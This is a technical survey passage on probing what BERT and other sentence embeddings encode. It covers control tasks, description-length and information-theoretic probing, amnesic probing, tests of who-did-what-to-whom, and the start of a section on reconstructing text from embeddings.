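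| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network beats the linear probe by 0.1 points when predicting real part-of-speech labels and by 21.6 points when predicting random ones. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real labels is therefore weak evidence that parts of speech are easy to read from the vectors. On the harder task of finding which word each word depends on grammatically, the same kind of network scored 92.3% with real labels and 93.0% with arbitrary ones.

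Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first contextual layer than on the second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but it was less selective (26.0 versus 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on recognising individual words.

Control tasks have a weakness too, because a high score on random tags depends on both the probe and how easily each word can be identified from its vector. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting a language model scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. Hewitt and Liang's measure would rank it as the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

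Control tasks also don't carry over directly to sentence vectors, because sentences, unlike words, rarely recur. If every sentence had a random label, memorising the training sentences wouldn't help a probe label new ones, so its accuracy would stay at chance. Memorising whole sentences therefore can't explain the scores on Conneau and colleagues' tasks. Memorising words could explain them, so it matters that the tense test used different main verbs for training and testing.

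A useful control has to test for the specific shortcut that a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this with newer language models. Its probes predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will let the model recover an answer. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels among states from the same position, and all 50 main probes beat it.

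### Measuring how hard the labels are to learn

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort it takes to reach a probe's accuracy. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the vectors, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label a probability of $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is 1 bit when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.15 bits when $p$ is 0.9.

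In the simpler of their two versions, Alice sends a small first block of labels without any help from a probe. She and Bob then train identical probes on that block, and she uses hers to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until Bob has all the labels. The total cost is

$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + c_2 + c_3 + \dots + c_B$$

where $n_1$ is the number of labels in the first block, $K$ is the number of possible labels and $B$ is the number of blocks. Each later cost, such as $c_2$, adds up $-\log_2 p$ over the labels in that block, using the probe trained on all the blocks before it. If the vectors represent the property in a simple way, the probe learns it from the first few blocks and the rest cost little. A probe that has to memorise words goes on paying for much longer.

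Voita and Titov measured both accuracy and the number of kilobits needed to send the tags in Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech tasks, using a probe with two hidden layers. On ELMo's word vectors before any context is added, the probe scored 93.7% on real tags and 96.3% on random ones. The real tags took 173 kilobits to send and the random ones 302, although accuracy alone would suggest that the vectors encode the random tags better. On the first contextual layer, the real tags took 96 kilobits and the random ones 515.

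The method also separates trained networks from untrained ones more clearly than accuracy does. In a second part-of-speech experiment, a copy of ELMo with random weights above its word vectors scored 95.7%, against 97.8% for the trained model. Sending the labels took 294 kilobits with the random copy and 192 with the trained model. Jawahar and colleagues measured accuracy for BERT's [CLS] vector, so two properties with similar scores could still differ a lot in how easily a probe learns them.

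### Why no vector can hold more than its sentence

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that the search for grammar in BERT's vectors has an answer before anyone trains a probe. They use Shannon's mutual information. For a property $T$, such as a word's part of speech, and any source of evidence $X$,

$$I(T;X) = H(T) - H(T\mid X)$$

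where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the property and $H(T\mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains for someone who has seen $X$.

The argument starts from the fact that BERT's parameters are frozen, so anyone who has a sentence $S$ can compute its vectors, $\mathrm{BERT}(S)$. Someone with the sentence therefore knows at least as much as someone with only the vectors, which means that $H(T\mid S) \le H(T\mid \mathrm{BERT}(S))$. Subtracting both sides from $H(T)$ gives

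$$I(T;S) \ge I(T;\mathrm{BERT}(S))$$

This is a case of the data-processing inequality, which states that processing data can't add information about anything. If BERT never produces the same sequence of token vectors for two different sentences, the sentence can in principle be recovered from the vectors. The inequality then also holds in the other direction, so the vectors hold exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does.

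The same reasoning applies to an untrained network, as long as it gives every sentence different vectors. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that we would learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about BERT. Contrary to Hewitt and Liang's advice, they recommend using the most accurate probe available, however complex, because an imperfect probe can only underestimate the true information. They add that selectivity penalises memorisation, although learning a language includes memorising words.

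Only part of this argument carries over to a single sentence embedding. Pooling is one more step of processing, so

$$I(T;S) \ge I(T;\mathrm{BERT}(S)) \ge I(T;\mathrm{pool}(\mathrm{BERT}(S)))$$

but the claim that nothing is lost assumes a one-to-one map from sentences to full sequences of token vectors. Pooling could break that. With fixed word vectors, "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" have exactly the same average. BERT's contextual vectors make such an exact tie unlikely, and 768 numbers leave ample room to avoid one, but that doesn't guarantee that every sentence gets a different vector.

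The best reply to Pimentel and colleagues is that what matters is how easily information can be extracted. A linear classifier would struggle to identify a sentence's tense from its letters, so BERT does something useful if it makes tense easier to identify, even though it adds no information. Pimentel and colleagues accept this as another way to interpret probing and ask for a rigorous measure of ease of extraction. Two candidates are Voita and Titov's code length and Xu and colleagues' usable information.

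Their own experiments show why such a measure is needed. They trained probes to identify parts of speech in 11 languages, using either multilingual BERT's vector for a word in context or a fastText vector for the word alone. If BERT's vectors are all different, each one determines its word, so it must hold at least as much information as the fastText vector. In English, the probe's uncertainty about a word's part of speech fell from 3.61 bits to 0.23 with BERT and 0.39 with fastText. In Turkish, it fell to 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 with fastText, and BERT did better in only five of the 11 languages. Even the best of the 50 networks trained for each estimate sometimes failed to extract information that, by this argument, BERT's vectors must contain.

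The same problem affects direct estimates of mutual information. *Bird's Eye* (Hou and Sachan, 2021) estimated the mutual information between BERT's token vectors and two kinds of graph, one showing a sentence's syntax and the other its meaning. It scaled the estimates from 0 (random vectors) to 1 (the graph itself) and found that BERT encodes more of the syntax than of the meaning. But if Pimentel and colleagues are right, the full set of token vectors holds everything that the sentence determines about either graph. The difference would then reflect how much of each graph the small network used for the estimate could recover.

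### Grammar in nonsense sentences

A probe that predicts a label easily may be reading a different property that correlates with it. In "The dog barks near the gate", for example, a probe for grammar might use word meanings to link "barks" to "dog", because barking is something dogs usually do. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (Hall Maudslay and Cotterell, 2021) tested this by replacing many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in ordinary English sentences with made-up words of the same grammatical form. The example might become "The florb drents near the stup". The paper calls these "Jabberwocky" sentences, after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. The parse stays the same, so a probe that reads only syntax should do as well as before.

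Two probes used token vectors from the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa to predict how far apart two words are in the parse tree. Both were trained on ordinary sentences and tested on ordinary and nonsense ones. For one probe, the percentage of tree links it got right was an average of 15.4 points lower on the nonsense sentences. BERT still beat the baseline, which combined fixed word vectors with word positions, by 20.4 points.

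The other probe's score is the correlation between predicted and true distances. One baseline always guesses a common tree for the sentence's length, and BERT's lead over it fell from 0.078 to 0.037. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 from linking each word to the next.

Some of what looked like syntax in earlier results therefore came from word meanings, though it is hard to say how much. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell point out that the probes may be at fault, since they were trained only on ordinary sentences, and draw no conclusion about how much syntax BERT knows. BERT had not been trained on the made-up words either, and its tokenizer would often split them into pieces, so some of the drop could come from unfamiliar input. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell add that the task greatly simplifies syntax. A five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees if the links have no direction or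 label, compared with more than a billion if they have both.

This experiment has no direct counterpart for the [CLS] vector, but the probes for tree depth and top constituents were also trained on ordinary English, where meaning and grammar are correlated.

A probe's labels can also correlate with another property, such as syntax. Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020), in *A Matter of Framing*, probed multilingual BERT's token vectors for semantic roles, such as who gives and who receives, under several annotation schemes. PropBank has five role labels in their English data and follows syntax closely. FrameNet has 189 and defines roles by the type of situation, such as the buyer and seller in a purchase. The choice of scheme affected the results, even on the same sentences. A claim that BERT "encodes semantic roles" therefore depends partly on which scheme defines the roles.

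### Sentence length and the number of propositions

Sentence length is the easiest correlated property to overlook, because longer sentences have more of almost everything. In *Verifiable but Not Predictable*, Li, Wu and Cui (2026) asked whether a sentence embedding encodes the number of propositions, or separate units of meaning, in a sentence. "The old bridge collapsed and two people died" might count as three. They trained linear probes to predict this number, using 6,093 Wikipedia sentences that human annotators had divided into propositions. The embeddings came from MiniLM, a small model from 2021, and two sizes of Qwen3-Embedding, from 2025, none of which is pretrained BERT.

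Three simple counters served as baselines for the probes. One counts tokens, one estimates the density of ideas from parts of speech, and one counts verbs and nouns that describe events. The length-adjusted result is the correlation between the human counts and the predictions after removing from both whatever token count could predict.

| Predictor | Correlation with human counts | Correlation after adjusting for length |
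|---|---|---|
| Token count | 0.81 | −0.04 |
| Idea-density counter | 0.66 | −0.18 |
| Verbs and event nouns | 0.57 | −0.06 |
| Probe on MiniLM | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Probe on Qwen3, smaller | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Probe on Qwen3, larger | 0.79 | 0.46 |

Token count beats two of the three probes before the adjustment, but afterward none of the simple counters has any useful signal, while the probes keep a correlation of 0.40 to 0.49. The probes also choose the sentence with more propositions in 67% to 71% of pairs with the same number of tokens, where guessing would give 50%. These embeddings therefore hold some information about the number of propositions that length can't explain. The probes could still be relying on something else that correlates with the number of propositions, such as commas or conjunctions.

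Li, Wu and Cui also report a pilot study that they had to retract. It used only 48 sentences, far fewer than the embeddings' dimensions, and they had whitened the vectors using the same sentences they tested on. The probe could in effect memorise each label. The plausible but wrong results suggested that the 2021 encoder was much worse than a newer one, whereas in the full study the 2021 encoder had the highest length-adjusted correlation.

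Cosine similarity failed at a related task, deciding whether a given proposition belongs to a sentence. Average cosines were between 0.68 and 0.71 both for propositions that belonged and for those that didn't. This result also comes from the 48-sentence pilot, but it isn't one of the retracted regression results. In the full study, a model trained to judge whether one text implies another, which read the sentence and the proposition together, was right 92.8% of the time. As with pretrained BERT, a probe could recover information from the vectors that raw distances didn't show. Here, though, the probe estimated roughly how many propositions a sentence has, which is much less information than what those propositions are, and the cosine test checked for specific propositions.

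### Information the model has no need for

A probe might correctly identify a property that the model never uses. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence implies another. They used only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with any answer. They then probed the networks' sentence vectors for tense.

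The probes did about as well on networks trained only on the past tense as on networks trained on mixed tenses. For a network that averages its vectors for the words in a sentence, the probe's accuracy was 82.8% after past-tense training and 82.9% after mixed training. The results for singular and plural subjects and objects were similar.

Much of this information came from the GloVe word vectors that the networks started with. When networks of the same design started from random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Even then, it made little difference to its accuracy whether the training data had varied in tense.

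A more tightly controlled, artificial task gave the same result. Networks had to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, "a" or "b". Ravichander and colleagues inserted a "c" at random in half of the strings. The "c" did not affect the answer, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. The probe was less accurate when the network's vectors were smaller.

These experiments use sentence vectors, but from older and simpler networks than BERT. They show that a vector can keep a property that the training task doesn't require. Recovering tense from a vector with a probe is therefore not enough to show that the model relies on tense.

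### Removing a property from BERT's vectors

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested for use more directly by erasing a property from bert-base-uncased's token vectors and checking whether BERT could still predict words. They first trained a linear classifier to predict the property. In the simplest case, the classifier relies on one direction, $w$, and removing that direction from a vector $h$ gives

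$$h' = h - \frac{w\cdot h}{w\cdot w}\,w$$

Now $w\cdot h' = 0$ for every token, so this classifier can no longer tell them apart. Another classifier might still find the property in other directions, so they trained a new one on the altered vectors, removed its directions, and repeated this until a classifier did barely better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

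The table shows results for BERT's last layer when the word to be predicted is masked, as in pretraining. All figures are percentages.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Words predicted, original vectors | Words predicted, property removed | Words predicted, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 84.4 | 31.8 | 57.0 | 33.3 | 54.6 |
| Named entities | 90.7 | 86.1 | 57.7 | 48.4 | 56.9 |
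| Start of a phrase | 85.5 | 59.3 | 57.7 | 56.9 | 57.5 |
| End of a phrase | 83.2 | 58.5 | 57.7 | 56.2 | 57.3 |

Probes detect parts of speech and the starts of phrases with almost the same accuracy, but removing part-of-speech information lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy by 24 points, while removing information about where phrases start lowered it by less than 1. The loss of part-of-speech information had the most effect on small grammatical words. Accuracy fell by 66 points on determiners such as "the", compared with only 9 on nouns. In some sentences, BERT then predicted "say" instead of "of", or "rotate" instead of "and".

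When BERT could see the word it had to predict, removing information about phrase boundaries slightly improved its accuracy. In that setting, Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between how accurately a probe predicted a property and how much removing that property reduced BERT's accuracy. They tested only six properties, too few to establish that the two are unrelated, but the contrast between parts of speech and phrase boundaries is enough to show that a high probe score doesn't guarantee that BERT uses the property.

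When Elazar and colleagues removed information about phrase boundaries from BERT's earlier layers, it did the most harm around layers 5 to 7, so BERT may use this information there and have little need for it at the end. Their method misses anything a linear classifier can't find, and it can also remove information that is correlated with the property being tested. For finer part-of-speech tags, it removed most of the 768 dimensions, and removing as many random directions also did serious damage. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) changes the information that a model encodes about relative clauses instead of erasing it, and measures the effect on whether verbs agree with their subjects.

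None of the removal experiments tested a sentence embedding. Elazar and colleagues altered the vectors of ordinary tokens and left [CLS] unchanged in the experiments on earlier layers. Mean pooling can't be tested in a similar way within pretrained BERT, because the model never averages its token vectors.

For sentence embeddings, though, whether BERT itself uses the information a probe finds is often the wrong standard. Ravichander and colleagues allow that probes are informative when someone uses the finished vectors for another task, however the information got there. Sentence embeddings are usually used this way. For example, if a company trains a classifier on frozen BERT vectors to separate complaints about past orders from questions about future ones, the classifier can use tense whether or not BERT ever did.

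## Controlled sentence sets: who did what to whom

"The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" have the same words, length and topic but describe different events, so a sentence vector can distinguish them only if it records who bit whom. Fodor and colleagues' dataset includes many such swaps. Mainstream embedding models did badly on it, but they had already been trained for similarity. The evidence on pretrained BERT comes from other sentence sets, in which researchers changed the roles or the structure while keeping the words nearly the same.

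### How averaging can erase roles

Averaging fixed word vectors gives the two sentences the same vector. Averaging BERT's contextual vectors needn't, but it can still lose the roles. Suppose BERT marked roles by adding a vector $a$ to whichever noun does the biting and a vector $p$ to whichever gets bitten. Then

$$(\text{dog} + a) + (\text{man} + p) = (\text{man} + a) + (\text{dog} + p)$$

Each token vector would show its noun's role, and the average would lose it. The average keeps the roles only if being the biter changes "dog" in a different way from "man". Multiplying word and role vectors has this effect, as in the tensor product that Jawahar and colleagues used to approximate the [CLS] vector. If $f$ stands for a word and $r$ for a role, the difference between the two sentences is

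$$(f_{\text{dog}}\otimes r_{\text{subj}} + f_{\text{man}}\otimes r_{\text{obj}}) - (f_{\text{man}}\otimes r_{\text{subj}} + f_{\text{dog}}\otimes r_{\text{obj}}) = (f_{\text{dog}} - f_{\text{man}})\otimes(r_{\text{subj}} - r_{\text{obj}})$$

The difference between the two sentence vectors is zero only if the two nouns or the two roles have the same vector. Its length is the length of the difference between the noun vectors times the length of the difference between the role vectors. If the role vectors are nearly alike, swapping the nouns barely changes the sentence vector, even though it still encodes the roles.

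### Encoders from before BERT

Ettinger, Elgohary and colleagues (2018) tested five encoders in *Assessing Composition in Sentence Vector Representations*, a month before Google released BERT. They wrote a program that generates thousands of sentences from a small vocabulary. All the nouns refer to people, and any of them can plausibly do any of the actions, so world knowledge doesn't help in working out who did what to whom.

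The role probe takes a sentence vector, a noun and a verb, and predicts whether the noun is the verb's agent, the one who does the action. For "professor" and "help", the correct answer is yes in "the professor helped the student", in its passive version, and in a sentence about a sleeping student whom the professor helped. Some noun-verb combinations appear only in the test sentences, so the probe cannot memorise them (the risk that selectivity measures).

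A negation probe has to decide whether "not" applies to a given verb. In "the professor is not actually helping the student who is totally sleeping", it applies to "helping" and not to "sleeping". The adverbs vary the distance between "not" and the verb. These are the accuracies in per cent, where guessing gives 50:

| Encoder | Does the noun come before the verb? | Is the noun the agent? | Is the verb negated? |
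|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | 55.0 | 51.3 | 50.9 |
| Denoising autoencoder | 92.9 | 63.7 | 99.0 |
| Skip-Thought, one direction | 93.2 | 62.3 | 96.6 |
| Skip-Thought, both directions | 88.7 | 63.2 | 74.7 |
| InferSent | 86.4 | 50.1 | 97.2 |

The autoencoder learned to rebuild sentences from corrupted copies, and Skip-Thought learned to predict neighbouring sentences. Their vectors encode a lot about word order, but word order is not a reliable guide to who did what in sentences with passives and relative clauses, and there the probe does only a little better than guessing. InferSent does no better than guessing, although it learned from inference labels, which should favour encoding who did what. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the good negation scores come from simply associating "not" with the next verb.

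In *Exploring Semantic Properties of Sentence Embeddings*, Zhu, Li and de Melo (2018) compared embeddings by cosine similarity instead of using probes. They built sets of three sentences, such as "Lilly loves Imogen", "Imogen is loved by Lilly" and "Imogen loves Lilly". The first should be closer to the second than to the third. Three methods based on averaging got none of the triplets right, while Skip-Thought got 4.7% right and InferSent 2.2%.

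Those scores exaggerate the failure, because the swapped sentence keeps every word and the original structure, while the passive changes both. One of the paper's passives, "Abigail is asked to bake some muffins", even omits the person who asked. A fairer test compares the passive with each of the two active sentences. Reversing the roles barely changed the average cosine, which went from 0.834 to 0.823 for Skip-Thought and from 0.937 to 0.941 for InferSent.

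Results were better again for negation. For sentences such as "The man is talking on the telephone", InferSent placed the version with "chatting" closer than the version with "isn't talking" in 91.1% of triplets, Skip-Thought did so in 78.2%, and averaged GloVe vectors in 13.1%. InferSent had learned from labelled contradictions, many of which involve negation. *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task* (2017) also found that distances between sentence vectors from the competing inference systems clearly reflected negation. None of these systems is BERT, so the results don't show whether distances between pretrained BERT's sentence vectors reflect negation.

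### The same design applied to BERT

Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, ran a role-swap test on the base-sized BERT without further training. They compared the last-layer [CLS] vector of each of 94 sentences with the vectors of four altered versions. Before computing cosine similarity, they standardized each of the 768 dimensions using its average and spread over a large collection of sentences, so that a few dominant dimensions couldn't determine the result. For comparison, 117 people rated the similarity of sentence pairs from the same set.

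| Version of "The lawyer saved the author" | Roles | Closeness in BERT | Closeness for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author saved the lawyer | Reversed | 1st | Joint last |
| The author was saved by the lawyer | Same | 2nd | Joint first |
| The attorney rescued the writer | Same | 3rd | Joint first |
| The attorney was rescued by the writer | Reversed | 4th | Joint last |

People sorted the sentences by who saved whom. BERT's order can be explained without those roles. The two versions with the original nouns and verb come first, and within each pair the active sentence ranks above the passive one. Denning and colleagues report much the same result with mean pooling and with other layers.

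This experiment sets roles against surface resemblance, so it shows only that roles have less influence than resemblance. A second experiment tested whether roles have any influence at all. Each of its 50 sets describes two events, such as a man giving a woman milk and the woman giving it to the man, in 12 structures, including "The woman was given the milk by the man" and "It was the milk that the man gave to the woman". Denning and colleagues grouped the pairs by how many of three grammatical features differed, so they could compare same-role and reversed-role pairs whose structures differed about equally.

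When one, two or three features differed, BERT's cosines were not reliably higher for the pairs with the same roles than for the reversed pairs, although people rated the same-role pairs as more similar in all three groups. When no feature differed, the reversed pairs had higher cosines, but that comparison is uneven because reversed pairs can have exactly the same structure, while two sentences with the same roles and the same structure would be identical.

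Sentence vectors might still encode roles in a few directions that have little effect on cosine similarity. To check, Denning and colleagues trained a linear classifier to decide from the difference between two sentence vectors whether the roles matched, and tested it on sentence structures it hadn't been trained on. Its accuracy didn't exceed about 60% with any layer of BERT, compared with 50% for guessing.

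The same kind of classifier did much better with BERT's attention weights, reaching 79% with the best of the 144 heads, the fifth in layer 11. In that head, the verb attended more to the agent than to the patient (the one the action is done to) in most of the structures. BERT therefore identifies roles to some extent while it processes a sentence, but they have little effect on the distances between [CLS] vectors.

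The gap between 60% and 79% overstates the contrast, though. Each attention weight was labelled with the words it connected, while the classifier for sentence vectors had no such labels. Judging whether two unlabelled vectors have matching roles is also harder than identifying the agent from one of them.

### What the distances follow instead

In *Picking BERT's Brain*, Lepori and McCoy (2020) asked which word of a sentence most affects the distances between [CLS] vectors from bert-base-uncased. They used representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience that compares two sets of vectors by checking whether they place the same items close together. The dimensions of the two sets don't need to correspond.

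Take "The painter swims", "The painter talks" and "The lawyer swims". If only the verb mattered, the first and third sentences would be closest. If only the subject mattered, it would be the first and second. Lepori and McCoy turned each such hypothesis into a set of distances, by representing every sentence with nothing but the GloVe vector of its verb, or of its subject, and so on. The score for a hypothesis is the rank correlation between its distances and BERT's:

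$$s = \rho\big(\{d_{\text{BERT}}(i,j)\}_{i<j},\ \{d_{\text{hyp}}(i,j)\}_{i<j}\big)$$

Two hundred sentences give 19,900 pairs, and the researchers repeated the calculation on 100 random samples. For sentences like "The person moves a lamp", the verb scored 0.301, the object 0.185 and the subject 0.113. A verb that wasn't in the sentence scored 0.017. The verb also scored highest in the three other sentence types.

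All three words therefore affect the distances, and the verb affects them most. But the scores depend partly on GloVe. If BERT arranged nouns differently from GloVe, the nouns would score low even if they had a large effect on BERT's vectors. The experiment also can't show whether the vectors record roles, because the subjects and objects came from separate lists. "Painter" never appeared as an object, so a vector that recorded only the word would get the same score as one that also recorded its role.

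Another of their experiments did let any noun fill either position, but it used single-token vectors. In sentences like "The doctors by the cars are ugly", the vector for "are" reflected its subject slightly more than the other noun (0.524 against 0.478, with 0.440 for a noun from outside the sentence). Since "cars" is closer to the verb than "doctors" is, this small preference follows grammar rather than proximity.

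The [CLS] vector looks worse on natural text. *The Universe of Utterances According to BERT* (Nikolaev and Padó, 2023) started with 6,507 varied English sentences and no list of properties to look for. It identified the directions in which bert-base-cased's pooler output varies most, then examined the sentences at the two ends of each. The top direction accounted for more than half of the variation, and the top three together accounted for 76%.

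The first direction had headings such as "High school career" at one end and mostly long sentences with rare words at the other. The second had short conversational replies like "Yeah, I bet." at one end, and the third, whose correlation with sentence length was 0.57, had short quotations. Nikolaev and Padó conclude that these vectors distinguish the kinds of sentence that appear in particular contexts, which is useful for next-sentence prediction, and that they seem to depend little on what the sentences mean.

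That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. They inspected by hand only the extremes of five directions, in a collection that mixes headings, dialogue and recipes, where differences of genre were bound to be large. They didn't test mean pooling, and the pooler output is the vector that next-sentence prediction shaped most directly. Still, if three directions with no clear link to meaning account for three-quarters of the variation, as the study found, who did what to whom can have only a small effect on raw distances.

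### Noticing that a sentence is odd

Mean-pooled vectors do reflect some swaps. In *Variation and generality in encoding of syntactic anomaly information in sentence embeddings*, Wu and Ettinger (2021) trained probes to tell ordinary sentences from altered ones. They averaged the last-layer token vectors of a later version of bert-large, which was trained to predict whole words instead of fragments. Their example sentence is "A man wearing a yellow scarf rides a bike". The last column shows how well a probe recognised each type of change after training only on the other three.

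| Change | Averaged GloVe | Skip-Thought | BERT | BERT, trained on the other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "scarf yellow" | 50.0 | 71.8 | 83.5 | 74.0 |
| "a bike rides" | 50.0 | 87.1 | 93.6 | 83.6 |
| "A bike ... rides a man" | 50.0 | 59.0 | 81.2 | 72.6 |
| "A man ... ride a bike" | 56.5 | 75.7 | 87.5 | 71.3 |

In the role swap (third row), both versions contain the same words, so averaged GloVe vectors cannot distinguish them, and BERT's 81.2% must come from information about how the words are arranged. A linear probe did almost as well, with 80.5%.

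But most of these swaps produce nonsense, such as bikes riding men or wearing scarves, so a probe could succeed by detecting implausible neighbours without identifying the rider. Wu and Ettinger's swap probe wrongly flagged 4.8% of 10,000 unaltered sentences, often where the subject was unusual, such as "bases". They expect swaps that leave an acceptable sentence, such as "man bites dog", to be rare in their data, but those are the swaps that matter for a test of roles.

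The last column supports the idea of a general signal of oddity. A BERT probe trained on misplaced adjectives, misplaced verbs and wrong verb endings still classified 72.6% of role-swapped and ordinary sentences correctly, compared with 51.4% for Skip-Thought, which is barely better than guessing. Wu and Ettinger take this as a sign that BERT encodes a somewhat general notion of syntactic anomaly, though they can't separate it from a signal that the sentence is improbable, which training to predict words in context would encourage. A vector could carry either signal without encoding who did what to whom.

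### Reading off the subject, verb and object

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, used sentences in which plausibility gives no clue to who did what to whom. Every sentence follows the template "the [noun] will [verb] the [noun]", with 77 occupations as nouns and five verbs (see, help, visit, teach and call). "The linguist will help the chef" is as plausible as the reverse. They trained separate linear probes to identify the subject, verb and object from the sentence embeddings of three models: EmbeddingGemma, a Qwen3 model, and a version of ModernBERT (a later redesign of BERT) with further training for search.

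The probes were right at least 99.2% of the time on new sentences, except for the object in ModernBERT, where they were right 96.5% of the time. Guessing would be right 1.3% of the time. One vector can therefore encode two interchangeable nouns and the role of each in a form that a linear probe can read.

Zhang and McCoy also fitted the word-times-role formula to the embeddings, and it accounted for at least 90% of the variation in each model. To test whether the formula extends to new pairings of noun and role, they fitted it again to sentences in which seven of the nouns never appeared as subjects and seven others never appeared as objects. It still accounted for 95% of the variation on average in sentences with the missing pairings, compared with 97% in sentences with pairings included in the fit. A noun's embedding as an object is thus largely predictable from its embedding as a subject.

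The small vocabulary limits what we can conclude from the near-perfect scores. There are only 77 × 77 × 5 = 29,645 possible sentences, so identifying one takes about 15 bits, roughly as many as identifying a single token in BERT's vocabulary. Each noun also appears about 300 times in each role during training, which lets the probe learn a separate pattern for every noun in every role. The scores don't show that a probe could find the object of an ordinary sentence, which might contain any of thousands of nouns, along with adjectives, clauses and names encoded in the same 768 numbers.

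The single template is a more serious limit. The subject is always the second word and the object always the sixth, so a probe trained to identify the subject might only be identifying the second word. This matters because Ettinger and colleagues' probes could read word order from the older encoders with about 90% accuracy, but roles with little more than 60%. Including passive sentences would separate role from position. This ModernBERT also had further training for search, so its scores are weak evidence about the BERT of 2018.

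### Absent, or present but faint?

Invented numbers show how roles can be perfectly readable and yet lose out in cosine similarity. Suppose a vector has two numbers for "dog", two for "man" and one for the passive. The first number in each pair shows that the noun occurs, and the second is 0.1 if it did the biting and −0.1 if it got bitten:

| Sentence | Vector | Cosine with the first |
|---|---|---|
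| The dog bit the man | (1, 0.1, 1, −0.1, 0) | 1.00 |
| The man bit the dog | (1, −0.1, 1, 0.1, 0) | 0.98 |
| The man was bitten by the dog | (1, 0.1, 1, −0.1, 1) | 0.82 |

The sentence with the roles swapped is closer to the original than the paraphrase is, as Denning and colleagues found in BERT. A probe using the second number still identifies the biter every time. The paraphrase's low ranking is therefore not evidence that the embedding lacks information about who did what to whom.

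BERT can't store roles quite this neatly. Denning and colleagues rescaled every dimension, which would have enlarged a dimension with small values devoted to roles, but the sentences with swapped roles still came out closer. Any information about roles must be spread thinly over many dimensions that also encode other things.

Pretrained BERT's vectors very likely contain information about roles, but the distances between them reflect it only weakly. Probes can detect from these vectors that neighbouring words have changed places, or that a bike is riding a man, and anyone who can recover the word order and the form of the verb can work out the roles. It is less certain that a simple probe can identify the agent whatever the sentence structure. The only direct attempt on BERT, which used pairs of vectors, did barely better than guessing, and the near-perfect scores come from a retrained successor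 and one sentence pattern. Applying Ettinger and colleagues' role probe to BERT's [CLS] and mean-pooled vectors would be a much better test.

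## Reconstruction: how much of the sentence can be recovered

If a program can reliably rebuild "the dog bit the man" from its embedding, the embedding must encode who bit whom, even if cosine similarity and simple probes don't detect it. Reconstruction, also called inversion, is therefore a more direct test of what a sentence vector contains. One method recovers about 60% of a sentence's words, but not their order, from mean-pooled pretrained BERT embeddings. Another recovers 92% of short passages exactly, including punctuation, from the embeddings of a later encoder trained for search.

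Much of this research comes from computer security. Companies often store embeddings in place of private text, and researchers want to know whether a thief could recover the text from them.

### What the decoder starts from

Reconstruction is much easier from all of BERT's token vectors than from one pooled vector, because each token vector can help identify its own word. Literary scholars would like to share copyrighted books as token vectors, so InvBERT, a 2021 project by Kugler and colleagues, tries to recover the text from them. Kim and colleagues' "reconstruction probing" measures how much one token's contextual vector helps a masked language model predict the tokens around it. Because both methods use token vectors, neither shows what information remains after pooling.

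Subramani, Bowman and Cho worked in the opposite direction in 2019. They froze a language model that writes text and searched for a vector that would make it produce a chosen sentence. With models of moderate size, this worked nearly every time. It shows that one vector has room to specify a sentence, but they found the vector by using the sentence itself, so the result tells us nothing about the vector that BERT would assign. (Encoders such as SONAR, which learn together with a decoder, are different again, since their training rewards reversibility.)

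A stricter test provides the relevant evidence about sentence embeddings. Researchers embed a sentence in the usual way, then give a decoder only the finished vector. The decoder is a separate program trained on other sentences and their embeddings, and the encoder stays frozen.

### Recovering words from pretrained BERT

Song and Raghunathan (2020), in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, ran this test on mean-pooled vectors from the original 12-layer BERT. They tried to recover the unordered set of words in each of 100,000 sentences from a large collection of books. They trained their decoders on either 200,000 other sentences from the same collection or 800,000 from Wikipedia.

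Two of their methods use BERT's weights. The more obvious one searches for an input that reproduces the target embedding. Words are discrete, so the search can't move gradually from "dog" to "cat". Instead, it fills each position with a weighted blend of all the word vectors in the vocabulary and adjusts the weights $Z$ to minimise

$$\lVert \Phi(\text{blend}(Z)) - \Phi(x^*)\rVert^2$$

where $\Phi$ is BERT with mean pooling and $x^*$ is the hidden sentence. At the end, it takes the word with the largest weight at each position.

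The other method first learns a linear map $M$ from BERT's final embedding back to the average of the sentence's input word vectors, before any layer has mixed them. It then looks for a few words whose vectors add up to that average:

$$\min_{z\ge 0}\ \lVert V^{\top} z - M(\Phi(x^*))\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$$

Here $V$ contains the vocabulary's word vectors and $z$ has one weight per word. The last term pushes most of the weights to zero, because a sentence uses only a few of the available words.

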